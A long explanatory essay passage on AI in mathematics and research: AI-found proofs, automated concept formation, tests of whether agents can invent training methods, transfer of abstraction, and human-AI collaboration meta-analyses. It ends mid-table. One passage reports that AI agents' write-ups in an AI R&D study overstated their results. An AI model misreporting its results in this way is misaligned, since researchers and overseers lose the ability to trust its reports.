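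The proof was released before anyone had made it readable. Aaronson wrote on 7 October that apparently almost none of the new proofs had yet been understood by a human. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked OpenAI's model Astra what the noise test was supposed to guarantee, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered across the paper.

### The cheapest network in linear time

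Suppose an electricity company wants to connect four towns, and the possible lines cost 1 (A–B), 2 (B–C), 3 (A–C), 4 (C–D) and 5 (B–D). The cheapest network that connects all the towns, known as the minimum spanning tree, uses the lines that cost 1, 2 and 4. The other two are left out because each is the most expensive line in a loop.

A simple method for finding a graph's minimum spanning tree sorts the lines by weight, from lowest to highest, and adds each one that doesn't close a loop. Sorting *m* lines by comparing their weights takes a number of steps that grows like *m* log *m*. For decades, computer scientists wanted to know whether a program could find the tree in linear time, meaning at most a fixed multiple of *m* steps, without making random choices.

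They had come very close. *Linear-Time Pointer-Machine Algorithms for Path-Evaluation Problems on Trees and Graphs* lists the main results. Karger, Klein and Tarjan found a randomized linear-time algorithm. Chazelle found one without randomness that takes about *m* α steps, where α grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network anyone could build. Pettie and Ramachandran found an algorithm that is as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, but nobody could work out its running time.

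Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) closed the gap in November with *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. Aaronson (2026) quotes their statement in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", the model 6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

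The knowledge that linear time is possible without randomness was certainly new. If the new algorithm uses the costs only by comparing them, then Pettie and Ramachandran's algorithm must also run in linear time, since it is never slower by more than a constant factor. In that case, a linear-time algorithm had existed for years without anyone knowing that it ran in linear time. The researchers' statement establishes where the ideas came from, but not how much they differ from earlier algorithms. No specialist has described these ideas in the way that Moshkovitz described the new code.

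In this case, people did more of the work after the discovery. The problem was well known, and Moshkovitz had also spent about two years on it. Specialists took responsibility for checking and explaining the result. Their paper is evidence that a model can supply the main ideas of a major result, even when the check the researchers describe is their own reading.

### A mathematician and a model on the Riemann hypothesis

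The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a known estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude, the company's AI model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work.

Alpöge decided to combine two quite different ideas that already worked together in a toy setting, and found the right full-scale setting for them. Claude then took the lead. An older proof of a related statement relies on multiplicity, the number of times a root counts. For example, (*x* − 1)² has the root 1 twice. Multiplicity has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, so the new proof uses a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which imitates it. Claude suggested a chain of √*X* steps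 for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, or about a thousand steps for a sum up to a million.

By this account, the mathematician supplied an analogy and the model found much of what was needed to make it work. Alpöge is an enthusiastic participant who works for Claude's maker, and the letter was written afterwards, so it is a less reliable record of who proposed what than a log would be. Some of the starting material may also have come from a machine, because the letter's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October.

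*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean and had no accompanying paper in English. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it the next day, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). The proof still needs to be made readable, and Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively.

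### Old tools and distant ideas

Other results from 2026 relied more visibly on known methods. On 23 November, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of a conjecture by Leslie Valiant known as VP ≠ VNP. It concerns two quantities that look almost the same. For a grid of numbers with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For an *n* × *n* grid, the number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows only like a fixed power of *n*. Valiant conjectured that no such power is enough for the permanent. Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of the form

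$$e^{c(\log n)^{4/3}} = n^{\,c(\log n)^{1/3}}$$

where *c* is a positive constant. The exponent on the right keeps growing with *n*, so the bound eventually exceeds every fixed power.

Aaronson, who had only begun to study the two proofs, thought their techniques looked similar. Both start with an elaborate kind of compression and end with diagonalisation, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". Diagonalisation constructs an object that differs from every item on a list in at least one place, and Georg Cantor used it in the 19th century to show that some infinities are larger than others. Neither proof uses the geometric programme that people had developed for this question, so the systems reached the result by a route that specialists had not found.

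In May, OpenAI's counterexample refuted Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the counterexample innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. The counterexample's novelty lay in connecting known ideas, as it did when René Descartes used algebra to do geometry, so anyone who calls it mere combination would have to say the same of his work.

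OpenAI's October release contains examples that come closer to new ideas. One manuscript gives a method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices in about *n*<sup>2.25</sup> steps, down from *n*<sup>2.37</sup>, and Aaronson describes the approach as completely different from earlier ones. However, the release is a collection of successes, so readers can't tell from it how often the same model tried to invent something and failed.

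### FERMAT: deciding what to define

In all these cases, people had decided long before what the machine should prove. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes FERMAT, a system that returns to the task Lenat gave AM, in which a program also has to decide which objects are worth defining.

FERMAT stores a theory as a network of definitions, conjectures and theorems, with links that record what each was built from. A definition consists of a formula, a Python function that tests the formula on particular numbers, and a collection of examples and non-examples. The function can also return "unknown", for instance when a full test would require checking infinitely many numbers.

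People supply the first definitions and a fixed set of rules for building on them. Nine rules make new definitions and four make conjectures, such as the claim that two definitions always agree. Z3, an automatic theorem prover, then tries to prove or refute each conjecture. The rules are simple, but they go a long way. For example, they can lead from multiplication and equality to the prime numbers in four steps:

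| Rule | What it does here | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Exists | Requires only that some *z* satisfies *x* × *z* = *y* | *x* divides *y* |
| Size | Counts the *x* that satisfy this | The number of divisors of *y* |
| Compose | Joins the count to equality | *y* has exactly *w* divisors |
| Specialize | Sets *w* to 2 | *y* is prime |

The number 7 passes the last test because its only divisors are 1 and 7, while 6 fails because it has four divisors. But the same rules could just as easily set *w* to 4 or 17, and most of the definitions they can produce are useless. AM relied on Lenat's heuristics to avoid such definitions. HR, a later program whose rules FERMAT extends, also used measures of interest that people had written.

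Tsoukalas and colleagues wanted the measure to be learned. In their method, EvoAbstract, a language model writes short Python programs that score how interesting a definition is in the context of the current theory. FERMAT then explores with each program as its guide. It receives a reward for every new object *m*:

$$R(m) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m \text{ is on a list of well-known concepts} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

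The method favours scoring programs that lead to high total rewards, and the language model writes variations on them. A language model also occasionally adds useful parts of the best programs to a library, as DreamCoder does, but the method filters new parts by criteria such as valid syntax and duplication, not description length.

Tsoukalas and colleagues found that FERMAT rediscovered more concepts with the learned measures than with the hand-written ones. They tested it in elementary number theory and in finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many members. One example is the set of remainders after division by 5, where 3 × 4 = 2 because 12 leaves a remainder of 2.

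This makes the search for concepts more automatic than it was in AM, but people still define success. A concept that no mathematician has thought of scores nothing, however fruitful, because it isn't on the list. The language model that writes the measures was presumably trained on text about number theory as well, so its measures may already favour ideas such as divisibility. A learned measure could guide a search beyond the list, but someone would then have to judge the results. Z3 can prove that every positive number divides itself, but it can't determine whether that property is worth naming.

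### Inventing a way to train models

AI research has no equivalent of a proof checker, but it does have measurable goals. Models trained with a better method, for example, should score higher. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, tested whether AI agents could invent such a method.

The test, InnovationEval, compares the agents with a recent human invention that the tested models had never seen. This was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. The agents had to find a method of their own that improved performance as much as SDPO. The result is the share of the human gain that they achieved:

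$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{starting score}}{\text{SDPO's score} - \text{starting score}}$$

If SDPO raised a score from 40 to 60, for instance, an agent that reached 43 would have achieved 15% of the gain. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved the best share, 15%, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Owen and Bye (2026) subtitled their summary of the study "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise" because the agents' write-ups overstated the results.

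Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. They already knew about SDPO, the human method, so their results are no evidence that they could have invented it. But knowing about it was not enough for them to match it, so the first two models may have scored low partly because it is hard to carry out and tune an idea, not just to come up with one.

The study's only standard of comparison was one published human method, which is a demanding standard because many training methods that people try also fail. Still, Prime Intellect, an AI company, found a similar pattern when it had agents without internet access try to improve a training procedure. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the components that worked best all resembled published ones. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy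 results.

AI can speed up research without inventing methods of this kind. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment by the research organisation METR, which estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Much of research is writing code and running experiments, so AI can speed it up greatly despite the poor results on invention.

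### What a checker contributes

The contrast with mathematics fits the view that AI systems invent more successfully when they work in a formal language with a checker. Lean rejects every invalid step and needs little computing to do so. A training experiment takes hours or days of computing, and a small improvement may be due to chance. A model can therefore discard thousands of bad proof attempts and keep the one that works, whereas an agent with a limited computing budget might build on an accidental gain. An agent can also describe a weak training method as a breakthrough, while Lean rejects a proof with a gap however the agent describes it.

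The evidence doesn't isolate the checker's effect, though. OpenAI used an unreleased internal model for its October proofs, and the spanning tree result came from a newer model than the two that scored 15% and 2%. The mathematical problems were also stated exactly, and each had a long literature. The spanning tree paper especially challenges a strong version of the view, because it reports that its authors checked the argument themselves. A reliable check by specialists may work almost as well as a formal one, at least when the argument is short enough for three people to verify.

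FERMAT had both a formal language and a prover, yet it still needed a list of human concepts to learn what was interesting. The model that proved the Unique Games Conjecture avoided this problem because its new code was worth defining if it led to a proof. A system that has to choose its own problems can't rely on a checker to determine which concepts are worth defining. Researchers could measure how much the checker matters for the rest of the work by giving one model the same open problems and the same budget, with and without Lean.

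## Whether an abstraction carries over to another domain

A mathematical idea is worth more if it also works on problems other than the one that prompted it. Even the small pattern A-B-A can carry over in at least three ways. Someone who has learned it from "dog cat dog" might:

- recognise it in new tokens, such as "moon river moon"
- recognise it in another medium, such as three musical notes that go high, low, high
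- get better at a different kind of task, such as finding errors in a program, after enough practice with patterns

Researchers use "transfer" for several kinds of generalization, and success at one is little evidence of success at another. The role variables found in neural networks, which depend on varied training data, carry over to new tokens, but this does not show whether a network could find the same pattern in a melody.

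### Scrambled alphabets

If a b c d becomes a b c e, what should i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of letter puzzles like this one. But GPT-3 had seen the ordinary alphabet many times in training.

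In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) changed the alphabet used in letter-string analogies. They moved up to 20 letters or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed solvers the new order. For example, if the alphabet begins a u c d e, replacing the last letter of a u c d with the next one gives a u c e. According to *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), a model with a general procedure should do about as well on such tests as it does under the usual conditions, while a model whose procedure depends on those conditions should do worse.

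On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75.4% across all the alphabets, compared with 48.8% for GPT-3, 45.2% for GPT-4 and 35.0% for GPT-3.5. People did about as well with the altered alphabets as with the ordinary one, but the models did much worse with the altered ones, especially with symbols. The models could usually name the next letter in a new alphabet, so they had understood the instructions. When the puzzle required one more step, such as applying the rule to a sequence that ran backwards, people's average fell to 35.8%. GPT-4 averaged 27.1% on these puzzles.

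In another test, GPT-4 and people had to fill the gap in a grid of digits. Replacing the digits with symbols barely changed GPT-4's score, from 81.0% to 79.2%, but it scored only 47.7% when the gap's position varied instead of always being the bottom right corner. People coped with both changes.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the scrambled alphabets had mostly tested counting. Moving two places along an unfamiliar alphabet requires keeping track of positions in a list, which language models were bad at then. When GPT-4 could write and run code, it used the code to look up positions and did about as well as people. It still had to find the rule itself, so it seems to have had the abstraction but to have failed at counting when it couldn't run code.

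Newer models vary widely. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five of them 1,200 puzzles in a scrambled alphabet, half with steps of one letter and half with steps of two:

| Model | Steps of one | Steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
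| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

In earlier research by Webb and colleagues, people scored 51.5% on the two-step puzzles. A scrambled alphabet therefore no longer stops the best of these models, although all the puzzles used the same scrambled alphabet, which was already public.

Some of the low scores may also come from how the answers were marked. If a d c b e becomes a b c d e, the rule could be "sort the letters" or "swap the second and fourth". Applied to m j k l i, sorting gives i j k l m and swapping gives m l k j i. Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer, and Qwen3.8-27B got 3% on two-step puzzles that required correcting a wrong letter. But when Webb and colleagues examined GPT-4's ten errors on puzzles of this type, every one followed a valid alternative rule.

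Changing the tokens in a puzzle can lower a recent model's score even when the rules stay the same. ARC puzzles usually represent each colour with a digit. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) replaced the digits with symbols such as "!" and "@". GPT-5.2's average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 had adapted too closely to the digits, though they call the experiment preliminary. The scores may also have fallen because the symbols made the grids harder to read.

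### The same puzzle as numbers and as a picture

In their main study, Beger and colleagues gave models the same puzzles as grids of numbers and as images. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 fairly easy puzzles about 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". Each model also had to state its rule in words, and the researchers judged whether this was the rule the puzzle's designers intended. In these results, the models could use Python:

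| Solver | Correct, numbers | Correct, images | Stated the intended rule, images | Correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% | 27.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% | 18.6% |
| People | – | 73% | – | 7.3% |

The last column refers to number grids for the models and to images for people, who saw only images. The researchers could not classify about 19% of people's rules. Excluding those rules, the human figure is 8.9%.

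In one puzzle, solvers had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. It fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The rule also would not work on a picture, where colours have no numbers.

Accuracy on number grids therefore overstated how often the models had found the intended abstraction, while accuracy on images understated it. All three models stated the intended rule for more image puzzles than they solved. They often misjudged the size of the grid, and without Python to analyse the pictures, o3 solved only 5.6% of the image puzzles.

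The study does not show whether a model can carry a rule from one medium to the other, because the models received each version separately, with no memory of the other. A more direct test would give the examples as numbers and the test grid as a picture. People might also use number-based shortcuts if they saw the number grids.

The three models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with the leading models of 2026. The closest study is *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), which used only text and did not check stated rules. It generated 1,600 new puzzles about the same 16 concepts and tested eight open models. The models averaged 54.4% on the original puzzles, which have been public since 2023, and 31.2% on the new ones. Earlier exposure to the original puzzles may explain part of the gap, but some of the new puzzles may also be harder. For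 example, the new counting puzzles present their answers in a more complicated way.

Each new puzzle had ten test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of all the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%. If it had an independent 63.5% chance on every grid, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles. It therefore seems to have found a reliable rule for some puzzles and a partial rule, or none, for many others.

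Mondorf and colleagues also compared Qwen3.5-27B's internal state for one puzzle with its states for two others, only one of which used the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object. In one middle layer, the state for the puzzle with the same operation was closer 73.4% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The figure was still 71.6% after they matched the puzzles for visual similarity. The model grouped puzzles more by operation than by the 16 human concepts. This suggests that the model abstracts across quite different puzzles, but nobody has yet altered these states to test whether its answers depend on them.

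### Training on mathematics, testing on everything else

Researchers can find out whether a skill carries over by training a model on one subject and testing it on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model tried the problems and received a reward for correct answers. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to imitate solutions written by a larger model.

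| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Science questions | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Questions about a conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

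Reinforcement learning raised every score, while imitation helped with science and planning but damaged other abilities. However, the starting model was a base model, which had been trained to continue text but not yet to answer questions. The very large gains in planning with both methods may therefore come partly from learning to reason at length and give a usable answer, rather than from anything specific to mathematics.

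In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) later trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B, by reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. This Gemma version had already learned to follow instructions, so it had less to gain from learning how to answer. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training helped it with programming but not with everything else.

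Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly changes which strategies a model prefers. In their simplified mathematical model, let *S* be the strategies that training most favours for a new problem and *V* the strategies that work on it. If *p*₀ gives the model's probabilities before training, the chance that it picks a working strategy afterwards is

$$P(\text{working strategy}) = \frac{p_0(S \cap V)}{p_0(S)}$$

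where *S* ∩ *V* contains the strategies in both sets. Suppose a model initially tries exhaustive search half of the time, a formula 30% of the time and a division into cases 20% of the time. Mathematics training favours the last two. If only the formula works on a new problem, the chance of using it doubles from 30% to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 60%. If only exhaustive search works, the chance of success falls from 50% to zero. The same training can therefore help with one task and hurt another without giving the model any new strategy.

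The researchers compared Qwen's attempts at 240 questions before and after training. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the account predicts. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the original model had not used in its 16 attempts at the same question. Those strategies may not be new, because a strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

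Training on games also seems to help models somewhat in other environments. *Connect the Dots* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on game-like environments, including a version of FrozenLake, in which a player crosses a grid while avoiding holes. The model improved on harder versions of its training games and, to some extent, in environments it had not trained on, such as a simulated computer terminal. The new environments still had a lot in common with the training games, because each required the model to learn from a series of related tasks.

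The clearest gains across domains come from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes models that predict how a computer environment will respond to an action. Researchers trained one on terminal commands alone, and its score on those rose from 32.8 to 47.0. Its scores also rose from 52.0 to 63.5 for software engineering, from 20.2 to 32.0 for search and from 53.5 to 58.5 for calls to other software tools. Terminal commands look quite different from tool calls, so the model learned more than a format for commands. But the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, which suggests that training mainly brought out knowledge the model already had, or taught it what kind of prediction the test required.

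How a model practises also affects what carries over to other domains. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on models trained to write mathematical proofs with textbook material. One that learned to look for the material for itself gained 4.5 percentage points on a test of reasoning with specialist knowledge and 1.2 on a test of applying a given system of rules. Models trained with fixed material did worse than the original model on a test of searching for information.

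*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) proposes a way to estimate transfer during training. Each training step changes a model's weights in some direction. If the steps for mathematics and programming point in similar directions, training on one should help with the other, while steps in opposite directions should interfere. The method chooses what to train on next using this comparison and how much the model can currently learn from each subject.

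### Are models limited to what their training covered?

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues argued in *ARC Prize 2025* (January 2026) that AI reasoning was "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage". They thought AI could reliably automate a kind of task if the training data covered enough of the relevant knowledge and the results could be checked, whereas human reasoning did not depend on knowledge in this way. Their most direct evidence was Gemini 3's unprompted use of the ARC colour codes. When ARC Prize (2025) published the contest results, the best verified score for a commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 was 37.6%, or 54% with a special harness.

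GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games is evidence against a narrow version of this criticism, that a model can solve only tasks much like those it trained on. The games use only familiar concepts, so the score does not refute the broader version, that a model must already have encountered the concepts underlying a task.

The mathematical results mostly fit the charge that AI depends on extensive existing knowledge and a way to check its answers. The Unique Games Conjecture had a large literature, and Lean could check a proof. But Chollet and colleagues also described machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" as science fiction. The new code in that proof makes this look too pessimistic, even if one code is not a new paradigm. AI agents did much worse at inventing a training method, although machine learning also has a vast literature.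 The amount of existing knowledge therefore does not, by itself, explain where AI succeeds.

The charge is also hard to test because nobody can measure what the training data covers independently of whether the model succeeds. If critics take every solved problem as proof that the training data covered it, no result can count against them. CompressARC, one of the prize-winning systems that Chollet and colleagues describe, avoids this difficulty because it trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It has only 76,000 parameters, which start from random values for each puzzle, and it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles by looking for a short description of each one. A system with built-in assumptions about grids can therefore find some abstract rules without broad training data, though this result does not show how large language models find them.

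The contrast with people is also overstated. Webb and colleagues point out that people's ability to reason by analogy varies greatly with their expertise in a subject.

### How to separate transfer from earlier exposure

Huan and colleagues trained Qwen on mathematics alone only in the last stage of its training. Earlier stages had included a great deal of code and science. Qwen's programming score could have risen because it learned something from mathematics that also applies to programs, or because the extra training helped it use what it had already learned about programming, and the score would be the same in either case.

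Researchers can at least rule out that a model memorised particular test questions. Webb and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles in a newly scrambled alphabet, and it did about as well as with the published alphabet. They also tested a version of GPT-4 without code, whose training data ended before the puzzles were published, and it was about as accurate as the newer version. But a model's training data may still have included many similar puzzles.

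A stronger design would start with untrained networks and a complete record of their training data. One network would learn subject A, and another would get the same amount of training on an unrelated subject, C. Neither would see subject B before the test. The effect of A on B would then be

$$\text{transfer} = \text{score on B after A} - \text{score on B after C}$$

Suppose two networks each score 40% on B. After training, the one trained on A scores 55%, and the one trained on C, an unrelated subject, scores 50%. The first network gained 15 points, but only 5 of them came from something specific to A. The other 10 came from something any training would provide, such as learning how to give an answer. Huan and colleagues did not train a network on an unrelated subject for comparison.

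Mondorf and colleagues' puzzle generator would suit this design because it assembles each puzzle from a layout, a way to select objects and an action. Researchers could withhold from training every puzzle that recolours the objects in a container, but keep puzzles that recolour other objects and puzzles that move the objects in a container. A network that solved the withheld puzzles would have to combine two abstractions it had seen only separately. To test transfer to another medium, researchers could train a network on text and images from other puzzles, then give it the examples for a withheld puzzle as text and the test grid as an image.

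Such experiments are practical with small networks. Mondorf and colleagues trained one with 18 million parameters from scratch on their puzzles. With three examples of each puzzle, it solved all ten test grids for 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so for 58.3%, more than any of the language models they tested. Because it had trained on examples of every puzzle, the test covered new grids but not new rules. For large commercial models, only the developers could run the full comparison, by training two versions that differ in a single subject.

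## Whether humans and machines together do better than either alone

The idea that people and computers should share intellectual work is older than most of the systems described so far. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers would do the routine work, such as plotting graphs, running simulations and testing models against data.

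Licklider, a psychologist, tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. In one case, he wanted to compare six experiments that had measured the same thing in different ways. He spent several hours on calculations to make the results comparable, and then needed only a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know. He admitted that he was a poor sample, since he had observed only himself.

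Licklider predicted that a person working with a computer would be much more effective than a person alone. That improvement is called augmentation, and even a pocket calculator can provide it. Doing better than either alone requires synergy, which means the pair must also outperform the machine. In 1960 the difference hardly mattered, because no computer could do a scientist's job by itself. Licklider expected this to change. He conceded that machines might one day do most thinking without people, and guessed that the partnership might last 10 years or 500 before then.

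### What synergy requires

People often argue that humans and machines together do better than either alone because machines lack some ability that people have, so a person can always add something.

But a pair can achieve synergy even if the machine has no such weakness. Suppose a doctor and an AI system are each right in 80% of cases and make their mistakes independently. Both are right in 64% of cases, only one is right in 32%, and neither is right in 4%. If they settle three quarters of their disagreements correctly, together they are right in 64 + 24 = 88% of cases, although neither is better than the other at anything. Synergy can also come from having different information. A doctor who has examined the patient may know of a symptom missing from the record, which would help even an AI that reasons better than the doctor.

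Some evidence from medicine suggests that humans and machines do better together than either does alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems, because the two tended to make different mistakes.

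Even when the machine has a weakness, people and machines do better together than either alone only if they combine their answers well. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes a study that used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. The AI alone was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in photographs. People alone judged about 55% of the reviews correctly, and people with the AI about 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. With the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%, which was better than either alone.

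Both pairs had room to improve. If the partners' errors were independent, choosing the right answer whenever either partner had it would have given 88% accuracy on the reviews and 95% on the birds. The people judging reviews must sometimes have been right when the AI was wrong, unless their errors overlapped almost completely, but they overruled the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

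### Two meta-analyses

Results vary between experiments, so Vaccaro and colleagues combined many of them in two meta-analyses. The first, from 2024, covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI that classify or predict. In the second, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. It covers only generative AI, such as language models, and shares almost no studies with the first.

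The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, speed and quality, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' *g*. Apart from a small correction for experiments with few participants, it is

$$g \approx \frac{\text{average score of the pair} - \text{average score of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If it is 10 points on some test, a *g* of 0.5 means that the human-AI pair scored 5 points higher than the baseline, and a *g* of −0.2 means that it scored 2 points lower. The baseline is the human alone for augmentation, and the human alone or the AI alone, whichever did better, for synergy.

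| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 106 experiments, 370 effect sizes | 420 papers, 1,955 effect sizes |
| Augmentation | *g* = 0.64 | *g* = 0.53 |
| Synergy | *g* = −0.23 | *g* = −0.35, from 171 effect sizes |

Both analyses found that AI helped people on average, but that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The margins of error for the two synergy figures overlap, so the figures do not show that synergy is becoming rarer. Removing eight unusual experiments from the newer analysis changed *g* from −0.35 to −0.20.

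Results also varied widely between experiments. In the 2024 analysis, human-AI pairs on average did better than either alone when the human was better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

The design of the experiments probably explains part of this difference. In more than 95% of the systems, the human saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. A person who ignored the AI would match the better partner when the human was better, but would fall short by the full gap between the two when the AI was better. Favouring one's own judgement therefore reduces performance much more when the AI is the better partner.

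Pairs also did better at creating something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), than at choosing from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). The gain on creative tasks was not clearly different from zero, because only 34 effect sizes came from them.

### Dividing the work

Licklider wanted a person and a computer to do different parts of the work, rather than both answer the same question and then pick an answer. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned the parts in advance, which was too few to show whether dividing the work this way helps. In the 2026 analysis, pairs that divided the work did better on both augmentation and synergy.

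Dividing the work between a person and an AI can help when each is better at a different part. Suppose a job has two steps, and both must go right. The person gets the first step right 95% of the time and the second 60% of the time, while the AI gets the first right 60% of the time and the second 95% of the time. Either one alone succeeds in 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% of attempts. If each does only the step it is good at, they succeed in 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. Nobody has to decide whose answer to trust, but someone has to know in advance who is better at which step. The advantage disappears if the AI learns to do the first step as well as the person.

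The evidence from the 2026 analysis is weaker than the example. Vaccaro and colleagues call their comparisons between types of experiment exploratory, because they tested several characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. For divided work and synergy, the *p*-value was 0.031, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 3% of the time if dividing the work had no effect. With several such tests, one result like this could easily be due to chance. Experiments that divide the work may also use different kinds of tasks, which could explain the difference. Even if dividing the work helps, the human and machine together may still do worse than the better of the two alone.

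The same caution applies to explanations of the AI's answers, which made no clear difference in the 2024 analysis but were associated with greater augmentation in the 2026 one.

### What the averages leave out

Few experiments test the AI alone. In the 2026 analysis, 451 experiments measured augmentation, but only 54 also measured synergy. Researchers can test an AI alone only on tasks it can finish alone, and these may be the tasks where a person can add least. The experiments leave out work that neither partner could do alone. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 may be an example, but Alpöge's account describes one collaboration and does not compare it with Claude working alone.

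*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out that most experiments in the 2024 analysis predate today's leading language models and often used simple classifiers. The 2026 analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it too will contain few results from the newest models.

The method also sets the standard for synergy slightly too high, especially in small experiments where the partners are about equally good. Every experiment measures the human alone and the AI alone with some error. The pair has to beat the higher of the two scores, which luck is more likely to have raised than the lower one.

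On the other hand, the estimate for augmentation may be too favourable, because smaller experiments tended to report larger benefits. That can happen when small experiments with disappointing results go unpublished, though a standard check for missing studies found none. The AI agents that extracted the data may also have made mistakes, and the researchers checked by hand only samples of 30 papers at each stage.

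### When a person should overrule the AI

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a person 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and each case has two possible answers. There are then four possible outcomes:

| | Human right | Human wrong |
|---|---|---|
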